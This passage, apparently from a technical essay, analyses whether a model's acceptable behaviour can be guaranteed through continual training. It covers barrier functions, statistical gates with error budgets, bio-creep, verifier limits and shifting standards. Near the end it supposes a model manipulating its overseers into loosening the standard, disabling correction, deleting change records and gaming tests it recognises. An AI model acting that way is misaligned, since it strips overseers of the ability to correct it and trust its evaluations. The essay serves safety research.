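Noise usually rules out certainty, but a guarantee that holds with 95% probability can last for an unlimited number of updates. This requires the chance of a mistake to shrink from one update to the next. If that chance stays above some fixed positive number, however small, the model will eventually leave the region.

### Why a constant risk is fatal

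Suppose every update has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking the model out of the region. The chance that the model stays inside for all n updates is 0.9999ⁿ, which is 90% for 1,000 updates, 37% for 10,000 and about 0.005% for 100,000.

Unbounded noise can create a constant risk of this kind. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) gives the example of a system whose next state is a chosen input plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The safe set runs from −1 to 1. Even with the best possible input, 0, the state has at least a 30% chance of leaving the set at each step. An earlier paper, *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023), states more generally that a system under unbounded noise leaves any bounded set with probability 1 if it runs forever, because a large enough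 disturbance eventually occurs.

Batch noise in training is bounded if the dataset is finite, because there are only finitely many possible batches. Many developers also cap the length of the gradient. But the guarantee survives bounded noise only if the pull back into the region is at least as strong as the worst noise. Suppose each update multiplies a single weight by 0.9 and then adds noise, and the region runs from −1 to 1. If the noise is at most 0.1, a weight at the edge moves to 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 at worst, so the region is invariant with certainty. If the noise is instead +0.2 or −0.2, decided by a coin flip, seven flips the same way take the weight from 0 to 1.04. From any point in the region, seven flips in one of the two directions will take the weight outside, so each run of seven updates has at least a 1 in 128 chance of an exit. After 10,000 updates, the chance that the weight has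 never left is below 0.002%.

### A bound for a limited number of updates

For a fixed number of updates K, a weaker form of the barrier inequality limits the chance of an exit. It has to hold only on average over the noise:

average of h(next) ≥ h(now) − c

where c is the largest expected drop per update. If h can never exceed some value h_max, then

chance of leaving within K updates ≤ 1 − (h(0) − cK) / h_max

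where h(0) is the starting value. If instead the average of h(next) is at least (1 − γ)h(now), then (1 − γ)^K h(0) replaces h(0) − cK. Cosner and colleagues trace bounds of this type to earlier work by Kushner.

The proof uses Ville's inequality and is easiest to follow when c = 0. The shortfall h_max − h is then never negative and does not rise on average, like the money of a gambler who plays fair games and cannot borrow. A gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 1 in 50 chance of ever reaching $50. Similarly, the shortfall starts at h_max − h(0) and must reach h_max to leave the region, so the probability of ever leaving is at most (h_max − h(0))/h_max.

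With a failure limit of 5%, h_max is 0.05. If a model fails 3% of the time, h(0) is 0.02 and the bound is 60% even when c = 0, which makes it nearly useless. If the model fails 0.1% of the time, the bound is 2% when c = 0.

The guarantee doesn't extend to an unlimited number of updates if noise keeps changing the failure rate. The bound is independent of K only when c = 0, and such noise can't satisfy that condition everywhere. When the model never fails, h is at its maximum, so noise can only lower it. So c has to be positive, and the bound eventually reaches 100% as K grows.

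Cosner, Culbertson and Ames obtain a second bound from Freedman's inequality, which doesn't need h_max. It needs a limit d on how far h can fall below its expected value in one update, and a limit σ on the standard deviation of h after one update. The chance of leaving within K updates is then at most

(v / (λ + v))^(λ + v) · e^λ, with λ = (h(0) − cK)/d and v = Kσ²/d²

The table shows both bounds for the model that fails 3% of the time, with c = 0.000001, d = 0.001 and σ = 0.0002.

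| Updates | Ville bound | Freedman bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | Below 0.000001% |
| 1,000 | 62% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 80% | 88% |

The Freedman bound is far better for short runs, but not for long ones. It also depends heavily on d, and the sharp edges of the safety basins that Peng and colleagues found would make d large. With d = 0.5, the bound for 1,000 updates rises from 2% to at least 84%. Nobody knows how to prove limits on c, d and σ for a language model across all the weights that training might reach.

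### Gates with an error budget

An update takes effect only if the gate accepts it, so noise in the updates can move the model out of the region only if the gate wrongly accepts an unacceptable model. The chance of at least one such error grows with the number of unacceptable proposals. If the gate wrongly accepts each one with a probability of 1%, and its errors are independent, the probability that it accepts at least one out of 100 is about 63%.

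The remedy is to make the tests stricter over time so that all the error chances together stay within a budget. For example, the kth test could have an error level of

0.05 / [k(k + 1)]

which is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.000005% for the thousandth. Since 1/[k(k + 1)] = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), neighbouring terms cancel when we add them up, and the infinite sum is exactly 0.05. The chance that at least one test ever errs is no larger than the sum of the separate chances. So the whole unlimited series has at most a 5% chance of a false acceptance.

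Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, build a method for self-improving systems on this idea. A Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test. Their gate works as follows:

1. Choose a candidate and freeze it, along with the current model and the scoring rule.
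2. Reserve the next error level before looking at any test results.
3. Compare the candidate and the current model on newly drawn cases.
4. Adopt the candidate only if the evidence meets the reserved level. A failed test still uses up its share of the budget.

The candidates may depend on everything that happened before, and the tests don't have to be independent. But each test has to be valid given that history, so the developer can't pick a candidate after seeing the cases used to test it. The evaluator also has to stay outside the candidate's control. Under these conditions, there is at least a 95% probability that every accepted change is a real improvement on the chosen score.

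### What the tests cost

As the error levels shrink, the tests need more cases, but the number grows slowly. If a candidate is better by μ, Wu and colleagues show that a test at error level e accepts it with probability at least 1 − β when the number of cases exceeds

(2/μ²) · (√ln(1/e) + √ln(1/β))²

For an improvement of one percentage point and a 90% chance of acceptance:

| Test | Error level | Cases needed |
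|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.025 | 236,000 |
| 1,000th | 0.00000005 | 631,000 |
| 1,000,000th | 0.00000000000005 | 994,000 |

The error level falls by a factor of 500,000 between the first test and the thousandth, while the sample grows by a factor of only 2.7. The first thousand tests still need about 580 million cases in total. The size of the improvement, μ, affects the sample size much more than the number of the test does, because halving μ quadruples the sample.

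Their controlled experiment aimed to improve a program that estimates integrals. The program could use seven levels of precision, and its score was the share of 36 integrals it estimated to within 0.001. Each of 2,000 runs had 40 rounds, and a nearby precision level was proposed in each round. The table compares four rules.

| Rule | Runs with a bad acceptance | Final score | Comparisons per run |
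|---|---|---|---|
| Accept if better on 8 cases | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Also pass a test at a fixed 5% level | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Also pass a test under the error budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Proper testing clearly helped here, but it took about nine times the resources of the quick check. The error budget had no measurable benefit over the fixed 5% level, since neither made any mistakes, but the fixed level carries no guarantee for longer runs. With a stricter accuracy requirement of 0.0001, even the quick check made no mistakes.

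When evidence is noisier, the budget can prevent the gate from accepting useful changes. In a simulation with improvements of 0.05 or 0.10 and at most 512 observations per test, the budgeted gate accepted 0.3 useful changes per run, compared with 1.3 at the fixed level. The budget reduced the share of runs with a bad acceptance from about 4% to 0.15%, but nearly all the bad acceptances it prevented were of changes that had no effect. Wu and colleagues calculate that with so few observations, no rule could accept an improvement of 0.10 more than 14.6% of the time at the tenth test.

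They also tried the gate on an image classifier. It accepted one round of further training, which had raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points on 25,000 sampled comparisons, and rejected the next, which had lowered it by 0.016 points. This shows that the procedure can run on a real model, but two decisions are too few to estimate an error rate.

*PACE* (2026) avoids the loss of power by using the same error level for every decision. A version with a decaying correction was so conservative that it sometimes missed the real improvement. As a result, *PACE* controls only the error of each decision, not of the whole run, and that guarantee is too weak for forward invariance.

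Reusing test results is a better way to reduce testing. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents BranchCert, a method that tests a batch of candidates against one shared set of scores for the current program and stops as soon as the evidence is sufficient. It also uses scores from earlier rounds to predict the results, which reduces testing further when the predictions are good. The guarantee holds even when they are bad. On six recorded runs in which a Qwen model with 9 billion weights rewrote its own system prompt, BranchCert decided every round correctly after reading an average of 19.4% of the scores. Here too, the guarantee covers the whole series because the error levels sum to a fixed total. But it applies only to scores on a fixed list of tasks, not to new situations.

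### Why "no worse than the last version" is not enough

A gate that never makes a statistical error can still let a model leave the acceptable region if it compares each update only with the previous version. Suppose a model fails 3% of the time, the limit is 5%, and the gate accepts any update that raises the failure rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. Twenty updates can take the model to the limit, and the next can take it past. After 100 accepted updates, the model could be failing 13% of the time.

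Drug regulators call this problem bio-creep. A new drug that is slightly worse than the old one passes as "non-inferior" and becomes the standard the next drug is compared with. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examined whether the same could happen to medical software that updates itself. It happened regularly in the paper's simulations under simple approval rules that did not control the overall error rate.

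Their definition of an acceptable update also requires an improvement on at least one measure, but this doesn't prevent decline when there are several measures. Suppose the gate tracks compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones, with a tolerance of 0.1 points on each. One update raises harmful compliance by 0.1 points and lowers needless refusals by 0.01. The next raises needless refusals by 0.1 points and lowers harmful compliance by 0.01. Both updates pass, but together they worsen each measure by 0.09 points. Fifty such pairs worsen each by 4.5 points.

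Setting the tolerance to zero would stop the decline, but then a finite sample would almost never be enough to certify an update that leaves the failure rate unchanged. Comparing every update with the original model is better. Feng, Emerson and Simon describe a policy that does this, but it uses a fixed error level, so its mistakes can still accumulate.

Requiring the total score to rise isn't enough either. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse agents that rewrite their own prompts, tools and code. Their gate accepts a change if the gains on tasks that used to fail outweigh the possible losses on tasks that used to succeed. They prove that the guaranteed gains add up over many updates if the steps' chances of error stay within a budget. But if the total covers both coding and safety, an agent could pass the gate at every update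 while getting better at coding and worse on safety.

The gate also stops working near the top of the scale. For example, with a 5% failure rate, a tolerance of 0.05 for change on previously successful tasks, and measurement errors totaling 0.02, it cannot validate any improvement once the average score reaches 0.9325. This ceiling matters for an agent with good values because it has little left to gain on safety tasks.

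To keep a model in the acceptable region, the gate should instead test whether h is at least zero for each specification score. The error budget works the same way, so the chance of ever accepting a model outside the region is at most 5%, which gives forward invariance with at least 95% probability over an unlimited number of updates. The gate doesn't have to detect an improvement, and the model can move freely inside the region. For a 90% chance of accepting a model one percentage point inside the limit, a calculation like the one above gives about 59,000 cases at the first test and 158,000 at the thousandth. The required sample still grows rapidly as the model approaches the limit.

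### Must a safe gate stop accepting useful changes?

A gate that rejects every update is perfectly safe, so a guarantee is worth having only if the gate still lets useful updates through. Scrivens (2026) argues in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* that a large class of gates will eventually stop letting them through.

Let aₙ be the chance that the gate accepts the nth proposal if it is unsafe, and bₙ the chance if it is safe. Scrivens wants the sum of all the aₙ to be finite, so that total risk stays bounded, and the sum of all the bₙ to be infinite, so that improvement never has to stop. (This treats every safe proposal as useful, which is generous.)

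The conflict between the two comes from a short inequality. A gate sees some description x of each proposal, such as a few statistics of its weights. Let p(x) be the probability density of x for safe proposals and q(x) the density for unsafe ones. If the gate accepts the descriptions in a set A, then

b = ∫ over A of p = ∫ over A of (p/q) · q

and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

b ≤ √(∫ (p/q)² q) · √(∫ over A of q) = C√a

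C depends only on how much the two densities differ. Hölder's inequality gives the more general bound b ≤ C·a^β, for any β between 0 and 1 for which C is finite. A gate that almost never accepts unsafe proposals must therefore also reject most safe ones.

Now suppose aₙ shrinks as 1/n². With β = 2/3, bₙ is at most C/n^(4/3). These terms sum to about 3.6C, so the expected number of safe proposals the system accepts stays below that total, however long it runs. The same argument works whenever aₙ shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p above 1, provided C is finite for a large enough β.

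Scrivens's main example has a million updates and a total risk of 1, so a gate that saw only unsafe proposals would accept one on average. Both densities are bell curves, one standard deviation apart. The best allocation gives each update an equal share of the risk, a = 0.000001. To achieve this, the gate must set its threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the unsafe average, which is 3.75 above the safe average. A safe proposal exceeds that with a probability of 0.0000872, so out of a million safe proposals the gate accepts about 87. The figure is correct. (The inequality with β = 2/3 would allow 272.)

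Scrivens acknowledges an exception for risks that shrink very slowly, such as 1/(n ln² n). Their sum is finite, but the sum of their powers a^β is infinite, and the best gate can keep accepting safe proposals forever. This changes little in practice, because the ceiling for a fixed number of updates still applies. A trillion updates with a total risk of 1 would allow only about 800 acceptances.

Collecting more evidence helps much more. If x is the average result of a behavioural test, its random error shrinks as the test gets longer, so the distance between the two bell curves, measured in standard deviations, grows with the square root of the number of cases. With a separation of 6.04 instead of 1, the gate could accept 90% of the safe proposals at the same risk, raising the total from 87 to 900,000. This takes about 36 times as many cases per proposal. Scrivens extends the theorem to densities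 that change over time, but only if the difference between them stays below a fixed limit, which it does not when tests keep growing.

Wu and colleagues prove a similar limit for their gates when the sample size has a fixed cap. In their simulation model, with at most 512 observations per test, the expected number of acceptances is finite, but it could still be enormous because their upper bound is 0.05 × 2⁵¹². If samples grow as in the table above, the gate has at least a 90% chance of accepting each one-point improvement, so acceptances can continue indefinitely.

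### Do safe and unsafe proposals have to overlap?

The theorem also assumes overlap, meaning that any set of descriptions with some chance of containing a safe proposal also has some chance of containing an unsafe one. Whether this holds depends on the description, although Scrivens calls it "structurally unavoidable". If x is the complete list of weights, and each setting of the weights is either safe or unsafe, no x can be both, so overlap fails. Overlap appears when the description leaves something out or the measurement is noisy.

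Scrivens's proposed alternative shows this. The "ball verifier" accepts a proposal if its weights lie within a distance r of a model already known to be safe, where

r = m / L

Here m is the safe model's margin and L limits how fast the margin can shrink per unit of distance. If both numbers are right, every model in the ball is safe. Scrivens contrasts this verifier with classifiers, but the verifier also sorts proposals into two classes, based on their distance from the safe model. It succeeds because safe and unsafe proposals do not overlap at small distances. The important difference between gates is therefore whether they have proof of a region without overlap.

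A companion paper, Scrivens's *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), tested 18 classifier gates on a 240-weight network that steers a simulated robot around obstacles. None of them met both conditions. One network classified all its training examples correctly and still had totals of 52 for false acceptances and 66 for correct ones. But most of these gates kept a fixed threshold, and any gate with a constant error rate has an infinite total risk. The experiment confirms that these classifiers were poor but leaves open whether better evidence could help. Two other methods, which had full access to the simulator, accepted 37 and 78 safe proposals and no unsafe ones.

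### How far the ball verifier gets

Scrivens compares the best classifier's 87 acceptances with about 500,000 for the ball verifier. The 500,000 figure assumes that half of all proposals land inside the ball. In the 240-weight network, that happened when the random changes to each weight had a standard deviation of 0.00033. At 0.01, the standard deviation used for the classifiers, the ball verifier's acceptance rate was below one in a million. The 500,000 acceptances are also all within a single ball, so together they can never move the model further than r from where it started.

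The strongest claim about a language model comes from an experiment on GPT-2, an old model with 124 million weights. Scrivens trained 147,456 added weights and defined "safe" as having a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) below twice its value after fine-tuning, which measures competence rather than values. Scrivens estimated L from perturbations in 100 random directions and multiplied the result by 5 for safety. All 50 random models tested inside the ball were safe, but at 95% confidence, up to 5.8% of such models could still be unsafe. The true L could also be much larger than the estimate, because random directions seldom include the most damaging ones.

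Scrivens capped the ball's radius at 2.53, so the estimate of L didn't determine it. Dividing the margin of 16.31 by the estimated L of 0.168 would have given a radius of 97. Inside the smaller ball, the margin never fell below 16.26, a drop of at most 0.05. The bound allowed a drop of about 0.43, so this result doesn't support Scrivens's conclusion that the bound is tight. Even outside the ball, only 8 of 100 models were unsafe.

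Scrivens also derives L from a formula for transformers, the type of network behind language models. This avoids the sampling problem, but the resulting ball is tiny. For a model the size of Qwen-7B, it has room for about two training steps.

### Moving from one ball to the next

A model that reaches the edge of its ball can continue if someone measures its margin again and draws a new ball around it. In Scrivens's experiments with a simulated robot arm, ten balls in a row let the controller move about 17 times as far as the first ball allowed, and the margin grew. With obstacles added, the margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 as training pushed the controller towards the edge of the safe region, and the balls became so small that progress almost stopped. In one of five repetitions with obstacles, the gate accepted 6 unsafe controllers in 400 checks.

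The largest test fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 200 steps. The ball covered 158 of them, and a check with ten adversarial prompts covered the other 42. The model passed every check, but ten passes out of ten are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. In a second run with 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of 49 checks and was unsafe at the end. If the model was safe at the start, a working gate would have prevented this. Scrivens presents these runs as a test of the mechanism, not of the safety check, but the mechanism depends on that check for its margin.

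Each new ball requires another measurement of the margin, which brings back the chance of statistical error. An error budget can cover this, where k now counts balls instead of updates. If a valid L were available, 200 updates with 42 checks would use only 42 shares of the budget. For a model one percentage point inside the limit, the 42nd check would require about 113,000 cases.

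## What if the data or the standard of acceptability changes?

The guarantees so far assume a fixed failure limit δ and a fixed set of situations in which to measure failures. As a model keeps learning, four things can change: the training data, the situations in which people use the model, the standard of acceptability, and the data the model's own behavior produces. Each affects a different part of the invariance condition.

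| What changes | Effect on the condition | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Changes where training pushes the weights | Robust invariance |
| Situations of use | Changes h while the weights stay the same | A reserve of margin |
| The standard | Moves the boundary | A time-varying barrier function |
| Data from the model's conduct | Makes the push depend on the model | Robust invariance, if the push has a known limit |

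### Treating the data as a disturbance

A disturbance is an outside influence that a controller cannot choose, such as wind. For a model in training, the disturbance is the data. *A Set-Based Approach for Robust Control Co-Design* (2023) defines a set as *robustly* invariant if every possible next state lies in the set under every disturbance in a stated class.

In the disc example, the data pull the model towards a point c. Suppose we know only that c is never further than ρ from the origin. On the boundary,

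dh/dt = 2 − 2θ · c ≥ 2 − 2ρ

The disc is invariant if ρ is at most 1, even if an opponent picks a new c at every moment. If ρ is larger than 1, the opponent can make the model leave the disc by holding c fixed at a point outside it. A supervisor who can add corrections of size m raises the threshold to 1 + m. If ρ exceeds 1 + m, the opponent can force the model out from every starting point.

*On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (Trodden, Maestre and Ishii, 2025) studies such thresholds for discrete-time linear systems in which the controller can measure the current state but not the coming disturbance. It gives formulas for disturbance sizes above which the permitted states contain no robustly invariant set, whatever the controller does.

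### Why no proof can cover all data

A robustly invariant set must contain every state that training could reach from any of its members. So if training on even one permitted dataset would move a model out of the acceptable region, no robustly invariant set inside that region can contain the model.

Under unrestricted training, some datasets can make an acceptable model unacceptable. The models that Springer and colleagues fine-tuned on openly harmful answers became far more harmful, so no proof of invariance can cover all data under those training settings. Guo and colleagues' runs on harmless data showed that even "everyday instructions" is too broad a class for some settings.

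A developer therefore has to restrict the data or the updates. *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems* (2023) notes that a robustly invariant set stays robustly invariant when the class of disturbances shrinks or the controller gains options. Restricting the data or the updates therefore can't invalidate an existing proof of invariance, and it may make a proof possible where there was none.

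A restriction on data is useful in a proof only if it limits how much the data can change the weights. A cap on the length of each update does this, but a ban on harmful content does not. If no update is longer than 0.0001, and every model within 0.01 of the current one is acceptable, then the model stays acceptable through 100 updates on any data, but the proof doesn't cover later updates.

Another restriction is replay, which mixes old safety examples into the new training data. In the disc example, if a share p of the data pulls towards the origin, the combined target is (1 − p)c, and the disc stays invariant for ρ up to 1/(1 − p). A 5% share raises the threshold only from 1 to about 1.05.

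Replay did much better than that in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026). Further training on 60,000 chemistry samples raised the success rate of harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Adding 3,000 safety examples brought it back to about 2%. Chemistry samples probably don't train models against refusing the way hostile data would, so the result is weak evidence about the worst case. Without replay, scores on two tests of values also fell. Models given value training from the start of pretraining kept their lead on those tests but had no clear advantage in resisting harmful requests.

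### Selecting training samples

Bach and colleagues tried to restrict the data without adding any safety examples. Their method uses the length of each training example's gradient to measure how strongly that example would change the weights. In each batch, it discards examples with unusually high or low loss, then keeps the 20% of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median length. They found that the examples with the longest gradients were often tasks with very short answers, which clash with an assistant's wordy style.

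They fine-tuned three models with LoRA on four tasks in turn: general instructions, school maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table shows attack success rates in per cent, averaged over the checkpoints after each task and over three random seeds.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| Random fifth of the data | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
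| EWC | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 |
| O-LoRA (separate directions for each task) | 16.5 | 23.3 | 6.8 |
| Medium gradients | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |
| Shortest gradients | 8.4 | 13.3 | 3.0 |

Selection clearly helped, and some of the benefit came simply from training on less data. Average task performance with medium gradients was about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning on LLaMA and higher on the two Qwen models. Choosing the shortest gradients was safer still, but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points compared with medium ones. (The paper says that EWC worsened safety on LLaMA, but by these figures it helped slightly. On HarmBench, a second set of attacks, EWC did do worse than ordinary fine-tuning.)

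For forward invariance, the worst checkpoint matters more than the average. Before fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 2.1% for Qwen2.5 and 3.2% for LLaMA, so both started below a 5% limit. With medium gradients, all three averages were above 5%, so each model exceeded the limit at some checkpoint. The rates also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17.3 points on LLaMA.

The filter also doesn't define a class of data that a proof could use, because it always keeps a fifth of each batch. If every example were harmful, the model would train on the harmful examples with medium gradients. The length of the update doesn't fully explain attack success either, since capping gradient length on Qwen2.5 reduced the success rate only to 31.2%.

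### Restricting the updates instead

Projection onto a certified region needs no restriction on the data. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method to confine much larger models. Many released models store each weight as one of 16 levels, so a range of values rounds to the same stored level. The method keeps each weight within its range using the same tanh device as InterContiNet, so the weights stay inside the resulting box whatever the training data.

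The check covered every constrained weight, up to 24 billion in one model. In two runs on a smaller model, one weight out of 1.4 billion left its range after the sixth update. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic applies to a real training run only if the computer's rounding doesn't push weights out of range.

So a model can be kept in a box even in high dimensions. The hard part is showing that every model in the box is acceptable, and here at least one was not. It had a perplexity of 2.1 million, when the normal figure was between about 10 and 30. Liu and colleagues therefore don't claim that tests of the released model remain valid after an update, but removing the update restores the released model exactly.

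The restriction also reduced learning. In one sequence of six tasks on a model with 8 billion weights, recall of newly taught facts fell from 0.761 to 0.376. Rounding the updated model and drawing new ranges around the result could restore room for learning, but the new box has a different centre, so the weights are no longer confined to the original one.

### A region that moves

When the standard changes, the boundary moves even if the weights stay still. The barrier function then depends on time as well as on θ, and the chain rule adds a term to the barrier inequality:

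∂h/∂t + ∇h · dθ/dt ≥ −αh

*Reactive Robot-Centric Safety for Autonomous Navigation in Constrained and Dynamic Environments* (2026) applies this condition to robots whose surroundings change, replacing αh with a general function of h.

Take a disc whose radius r changes over time, so h = r(t) − |θ|. Then ∂h/∂t is dr/dt, and ∇h · dθ/dt is minus the speed at which the model moves away from the centre. At the edge h is zero, and the condition becomes

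outward speed ≤ dr/dt

If the radius shrinks by 0.1 per unit of time, dr/dt is −0.1, so training must move a model at the edge inward at a speed of at least 0.1.

Suppose the data pull towards a point at distance 0.5 from the centre. At the boundary point nearest that target, the inward speed is r − 0.5, which is the fastest the disc can safely shrink. This limit is 0.5 when the radius is 1, 0.1 when it is 0.6, and zero when it is 0.5. Starting from radius 1, the fastest safe schedule is r(t) = 0.5 + 0.5e^(−t). If the radius instead shrinks at a steady 0.2, it shrinks too fast once r falls below 0.7, and a model that began at the boundary point nearest the target is outside the disc by about t = 2.2.

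*On Uniformly Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions* (Wiltz and Dimarogonas, 2025) proves a general result of this kind. It builds h as b(θ) + λ(t), where b is a fixed barrier function and λ is an allowance that enlarges the region. The allowance may jump upwards, but it may not shrink faster than the system can move inward. A developer could therefore relax a standard overnight but would have to tighten it gradually.

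If a developer lowers the failure limit evenly from 5% to 3% over 100 updates, training must reduce the failure rate of a model at the limit by 0.02 percentage points per update to keep it acceptable. If the limit drops all at once, a model that fails 4% of the time is immediately outside the acceptable region. The developer must either have kept the failure rate two points below the old limit or rely on further training to bring the model back into the region.

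In practice, the standard seems likely to tighten suddenly. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, lists regulations, cultural norms and newly discovered failure modes as reasons the target moves. A new failure mode adds a specification score that nobody had measured, and the current model may already fail it. The survey describes training that fits current preferences while a penalty keeps the model close to earlier aligned versions. Where the new standard contradicts the old one, that penalty pulls the model toward behavior the new standard rejects.

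### New uses and self-produced data

A change in how people use a model can move the boundary even if nobody revises the standard. If a share s of situations is replaced by new ones, the failure rate rises by at most s. The worst case occurs when the model handled all the replaced situations well and fails all the new ones. Ignoring measurement error, a model that fails 3% of the time will therefore stay within a 5% limit if no more than 2% of situations are replaced. If up to 0.1% are replaced each day, that margin is enough for 20 days without a new measurement. The bound is pessimistic, but a tighter one requires some knowledge of the new situations.

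When training data come from the model's own conduct, the model influences what it learns next. Suppose a single number θ represents the model, and the acceptable region runs from −1 to 1. Training on a fixed dataset with its target at 0.1 moves θ from 0 towards 0.1 and leaves it there. But if people reward answers that are slightly more flattering than the current ones, the target might always be 0.1 ahead of the model. Then dθ/dt = 0.1, and the model leaves the region after 10 units of time, even though each batch moves it only slightly.

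If a developer knows how the data depend on the model, they can treat the loop as part of the dynamics and apply the ordinary condition. Otherwise, they need a limit on all the data the loop could produce. No general tool provides one when the loop includes people's reactions.

Companies already train this way. Cursor's *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) describes training a coding model on data from its use. Cursor says that a full cycle takes about five hours and that it tests each new version for significant regressions before release. If such tests compare each version only with the previous one, small regressions can accumulate, a problem called bio-creep. Unnoticed regressions of 0.1 percentage points per cycle would use up a two-point margin in 20 cycles, or about 100 hours.

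### What a deployed model learns from

*Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, argues that the best deployed agents never stop adapting, because no finite training phase can capture the complexity of the world. But the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that the same weights hold a model's skills and its safety training. Learning during deployment could therefore overwrite both.

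The 2026 essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways continual learning could change an agent's values. The most direct is that developers lose control over what the agent learns from. Before release, they can remove training tasks that reward bad conduct and add examples of good conduct, but after release the agent learns to succeed at whatever job it has. The essay compares this with people who become less honest about their time when their pay depends on billable hours.

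Values could also change through reflection. An agent might come to treat its many values as special cases of one simpler principle, as when someone moves from common-sense morality to utilitarianism. Current models usually lose such conclusions when a conversation ends, but an agent with lasting memory could keep them. If many copies share memories or weight updates, a change in one could spread to the others.

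The essay supports these mechanisms with arguments and analogies, not measurements, and several other researchers disagree with it about how much agents will reflect on their goals. The first mechanism has the best experimental support, since narrow training data have repeatedly changed models' behaviour on unrelated subjects.

The risk is more serious when updates are unbounded than when they are bounded, because an agent can then drift arbitrarily far from the version that developers tested before release. The essay also separates legible updates, such as notes in plain language, from inscrutable ones, and treats both distinctions as matters of degree. Bounded updates help with an invariance proof because they keep the state in a known set, but they aren't enough for one, as the model with a perplexity of 2.1 million shows.

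For agents whose weights change in use, the essay suggests repeated character training, such as a small amount each day before the updated model returns to service. Suppose each day's work moves the model a distance d towards the edge at 1, and character training then removes 20% of its distance from the centre. Over many days, the model's distance from the centre when it returns to service approaches 4d, so it stays inside the region only if d is at most 0.25. If the agent also learns while people are using it, its distance before each correction matters too. That distance approaches 5d, which lowers the limit on d to 0.2. With d = 0.3, such an agent first leaves the region on the fifth day.

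Nobody has measured d or the 20% for a real agent's character. The success of replay makes the idea plausible, although restoring refusals may be easier than restoring a whole character.

### Should the standard be fixed?

A fixed standard is easier to protect because it removes the ∂h/∂t term and gives an attacker no revision process to capture. It may also be worth having for reasons other than security. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that some kinds of stability may be crucial for humane values and institutions such as liberal democracy to survive in the long run.

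Forethought also describes a way to keep values fixed while systems learn. For important decisions, an institution could run an unmodified copy of its original AI, brief it on the situation and ask for its judgement. That copy needs no invariance proof because its state has not changed, though it may still face situations that nobody tested.

The objection is that an invariance proof preserves mistaken values as well as good ones. A developer who had taken the standard of acceptability from American law in 1800 would have certified a region in which slavery was acceptable. Value lock-in is an event after which powerful actors can hold only a much smaller range of values than before. Forethought argues that AI could make it feasible to preserve a wide variety of values for millions of years, and that poorly chosen, inflexible values could be an existential risk. In an extreme case, an institution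 might stop moral philosophy by suppressing any reasoning that could change its values.

These arguments concern long-lasting institutions, but the same problem arises on a small scale whenever a method that resists bad changes also resists corrections. This applies even to a chatbot that a company can retrain next month.

An essay from August 2026 proposes a middle course of fixing the conditions that moral progress depends on and letting the rest develop. Its invariants include avoiding irreversible choices, keeping several independent sources of judgement, preventing any agent from dominating the others, protecting the basic rights of existing people and other beings that matter morally, and keeping a record of why values changed. Within those limits, an AI system would spread its confidence over many moral theories. When it met a new argument or experience, it would shift that confidence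 only as much as the new evidence required.

In control terms, the proposal is for the system to stay inside a set instead of tracking a target. It doesn't need to know the best morality, and it has to intervene only when events approach the boundary, like the supervisor in the disc example. The essay concedes that choosing the invariants involves a trade-off, because detailed ones leave little room to correct mistakes, but thin ones could still hold as everything people now care about is gradually lost. The list also contains moral judgements, some of which could be wrong.

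### What would be left for a theorem to protect?

A theorem could split the standard into a fixed core and a part that changes. Let h_core be the smallest margin among the core scores, with ∂h_core/∂t = 0, and let h_rest(θ, t) cover everything else. The region for h_core would have to be forward invariant under all permitted training. For h_rest, the developer could accept a weaker guarantee that the model returns to its region within some time after each revision of the standard.

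Several of the proposed invariants describe society rather than a model's weights, so they would have to be restated as measurable dispositions of the model. Examples include how often a model disables a way of correcting it, deletes records of its changes, or manipulates the people who judge it. This list covers less than a full account of good values, but the failures on it are severe. Certifying very low failure rates would still take millions of test cases, and a model that recognises tests could make the results misleading.

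The rule for changing the standard is easier to protect. Ordinary software can block any change to h_rest until several independent people have signed the new version, and programmers can prove properties of such software without knowing the model's dispositions. The proof would show that the required people had approved a change, but not that they were right to approve it.

A proof of invariance would also not cover how people came to approve the standard. The time-varying condition holds if training moves the model inward or if someone relaxes the standard fast enough. A persuasive model could therefore stay "acceptable" by talking people into a larger region while its dispositions got worse. The disposition not to manipulate those people is the most important part of the core, because every later revision of the standard depends on it.

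## What if the system chooses its own modifications?

In the examples so far, the model had no influence over how data changed it. An agent that can edit its own code or choose its own training data picks the update u itself, so its present values help determine its future ones. This could make invariance easier to prove, because an agent with good values has a reason to keep them.

### Why an agent might keep its goals

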